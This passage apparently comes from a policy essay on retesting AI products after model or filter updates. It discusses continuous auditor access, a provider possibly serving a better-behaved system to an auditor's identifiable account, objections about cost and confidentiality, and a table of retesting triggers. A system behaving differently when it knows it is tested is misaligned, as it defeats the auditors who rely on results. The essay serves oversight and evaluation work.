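The limit should also cover more than one measure. When DeepSeek replaced its model, a tester who checked only the extra money for funded elite founders would have seen an improvement, even though the gap in who received funding had become much larger.

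Checking such limits requires continuous access, which would let an auditor test at any time without asking permission. But keeping the auditor's inputs out of training could make it harder to test the system that ordinary users get, because the provider usually has to know which account to exclude and could then serve that account a better-behaved system. The auditor could check for this by sending prompts it doesn't plan to reuse from an ordinary account and comparing the results.

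The amended AI Act requires some developers to provide technical access for testing, but only to companies that turn the developer's system into a high-risk one. Developers can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out such a change, and the duty doesn't give independent auditors a right of access.

### Objections from providers

Providers may object to the cost of these measures, as did many of the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed. Rerunning an automated test may be cheap, but writing and checking new items isn't, and providers would also need staff to maintain the logs and investigate alarms. Cost is a good reason to require less testing for low-risk products, but a weaker reason to let a hiring tool rely on a year-old result after its model has changed.

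Confidentiality is also a reasonable concern, because a detailed log could reveal a company's product plans or help attackers get around a new filter. A random code that changes with every update would reveal only that something had changed, and the provider could give the details to a regulator in confidence.

The most serious objection is that requiring a provider to complete an audit before changing anything might delay repairs, leaving a dangerous jailbreak open for weeks. For example, Facchini records that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A better rule would allow the repair immediately, mark the old result as expired, and require a new test within a set period, such as two weeks.

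### A combined rule for retesting

An auditor can combine the three approaches by retesting after a significant announcement or a measured change, or by a fixed date if neither occurs.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new checkpoint in a product that changes a few times a year | Run the full test |
| The provider changes a filter or standing instructions | Run the full test through the affected product, including harmless requests to detect excessive refusals |
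| A change detector raises an alarm | Send a small fresh sample, then run the full test if the failure rate appears to have moved |
| Users begin to make different kinds of requests | Draw new items from current requests before testing |
| The provider discloses that earlier test items entered training | Run the full test with items from sealed templates |
| Nothing has triggered a test for a year | Run the full test |

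For the coding model updated every five hours, the auditor could spread the test over a month. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 fresh items in each wave, or roughly 37 a day. The result would average as many as 144 checkpoints, so it would describe the product people used that month but couldn't certify any single checkpoint. To limit spillover from earlier days, the auditor should randomly assign whole templates to different days.
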